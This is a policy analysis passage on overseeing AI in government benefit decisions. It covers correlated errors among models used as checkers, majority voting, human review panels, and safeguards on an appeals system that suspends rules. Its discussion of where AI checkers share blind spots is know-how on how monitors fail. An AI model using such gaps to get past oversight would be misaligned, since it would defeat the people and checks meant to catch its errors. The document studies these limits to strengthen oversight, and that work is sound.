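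The agenda's other main idea is to give courts and legislatures better AI of their own, since the executive is likely to adopt it faster. Caputo makes a similar proposal, arguing that government has long faced a tradeoff between being capable and being understandable, because expert agencies make decisions that judges and legislators cannot follow. AI could reduce this tradeoff by letting overseers ask questions about a huge record and find the assumptions a decision depends on.

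Caputo would require agencies to document each system's purpose, testing and versions, and would have courts defer to agencies that audit their AI properly. If the benefits office replaced the model that decides claims, different people might qualify although nobody had edited the rulebook. Caputo would therefore treat a large enough change as an amendment to the rule, and require the agency to follow a formal procedure before making it.

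Better AI tools for judges could weaken a check if everyone uses the same ones. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, are open to judges choosing AI tools independently, but they worry about one technology company's product dominating the judiciary. If an agency used that product too, a judge's AI assistant might miss the same flaw in the agency's decision that the agency's own system had missed.

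### Mistakes that the checker shares

Buying a second system from a different company to check the first helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

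Random picking is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because people as well as models choose some wrong answers more often than others. Forecasting allows a direct comparison with people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together exactly. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

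Newer models share many errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The paper calculates the equivalent number of independent judges as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* the correlation, so these three are worth about 1.4 independent judges.

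Correlated errors make a check much weaker. Suppose two systems each get 8 per cent of cases wrong. If their errors were independent, the second would miss 8 of every 100 mistakes the first made. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, it would miss about 60.

A less accurate checker can sometimes catch more mistakes than a more accurate one. Hossain and colleagues also tested five smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models were right only about two thirds of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models. By a rough calculation from these averages, one small model would catch about 55 of every 100 mistakes by a leading model, while another leading model would catch about 40. But the small model would also object to about a third of the leading model's correct decisions, so someone would have to work out which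 objections were valid.

Majority voting does not solve the problem. When models in the Colombian test chose a wrong option on a multiple-choice question, they chose the same one 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of these questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent. This comparison slightly understates the value of voting, since nobody would know in advance which model was best and the vote included some weak ones. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so an office could send every case on which its models disagree to a person. In this test, that would have been about two thirds of the questions.

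Medical cases show the same pattern. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a set of difficult cases from real patients, most of the seven AI systems chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice questions. None of them expressed doubt on any case it got wrong. The systems probably fail together less often in everyday work than on these unusual cases, but appeals also tend to concern unusual cases.

Careful selection should help somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by two models' writing. A chance-corrected measure of shared wrong answers was about half as high among the most dissimilar pairs as among the most similar. The relationship was modest but held on all ten sets of test questions. An office could run such a test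 before choosing its appeals system, which would be more informative than checking that the two systems came from different companies.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics have exaggerated the danger of using one algorithm for all decisions of a given kind. They doubt, for example, that it makes the same people more likely to lose every opportunity. They give more weight to the objection that a single algorithm uses less information than several different ones, though they do not think it decisive in general. That objection matters more for an appeals system, because its purpose is to notice what the first system missed.

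People and AI systems make different mistakes, which is a reason to keep some people in the process even where the AI is more accurate. A few people who examined randomly chosen denials could find a fault that every model shared. They would need the power to suspend a rule themselves, since the appeals system might never reach its threshold of 200 reversals. But human reviewers share errors too. In 114 Robodebt cases, the tribunal accepted income averaging without considering the law that made it doubtful.

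### Wrongful suspensions and overrides

A power to suspend rules will sometimes stop a sound one. Suppose the invented office adopts a sound rule and, under it, correctly denies 5,000 claims a day on the evidence it has. Each day 500 people appeal, and 40 of them win because they send a document they had left out. The appeals system would reach 200 reversals after five days and suspend the rule. KFF notes the same ambiguity in the Medicare figures, since a successful appeal may mean that the original request lacked paperwork.

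The share of appeals that succeed would be a better measure, because it is 8 per cent for this rule and 100 per cent for the faulty one, but the right cut-off is hard to choose. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* found that insurers reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that patients appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. A single cut-off of 50 per cent would flag Medicare Advantage and clear the other two, whatever the quality of their rules. The office could instead count only the appeals in which the appeals system found the rule itself at fault. That trigger would be more precise but would depend more on the system's legal judgement.

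Claimants could also deliberately trigger a suspension. A fraud ring blocked by an identity check might file hundreds of appeals with forged documents until the check was suspended. The office could require the reversals to involve unconnected claimants in different places, or have a person confirm the suspension of any rule that guards against fraud.

The consequences of a wrongful suspension depend on what the office does while the rule is suspended. It could pay every claim the rule would have denied, making 5,000 payments a day that it does not owe, or hold the claims and make eligible people wait. If there was a previous rule, returning to it is usually the best compromise. Fallon's argument for judicial review supports accepting some wrongful suspensions, because wrongly refusing someone the money for food or rent is usually worse than making an extra payment. The office could try to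 recover the extra payments later, but Robodebt, which was also meant to recover overpayments, demanded money from many people who did not owe it.

Somebody must be able to lift a mistaken suspension, and a small panel of officials who neither wrote the rule nor manage the budget seems better than the alternatives. The system that wrote the rule would be judging its own work, the finance director gains from every denial, and the appeals system may repeat its error. Rozenshtein warns that requirements for human review can turn into rubber-stamping, and the risk grows with the workload. A panel that can read the rule and the appeals when it sees two suspensions a month will probably approve whatever the software recommends when it sees fifty a day.

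The panel's authority should depend on the objection to the rule. If the appeals system has suspended a lawful rule because it seems harsh, elected representatives should be able to restore it by an open vote, perhaps for a limited period, as Canadian legislatures can do with laws that courts have struck down. If the objection is that the rule breaks a statute, the office should have to persuade a court or ask the legislature to change the statute.

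Officials who like a suspended rule have to defend it if the suspension lasts until the panel lifts it and publishes its reasons, whereas they could just wait if the suspension lapsed after a month. Robodebt's managers in effect overrode the tribunal hundreds of times without explaining why to anyone. If they had needed to publish a legal defence of income averaging in 2017, they might have asked for the solicitors' advice a year earlier, and they could not have kept the tribunal's objections private.
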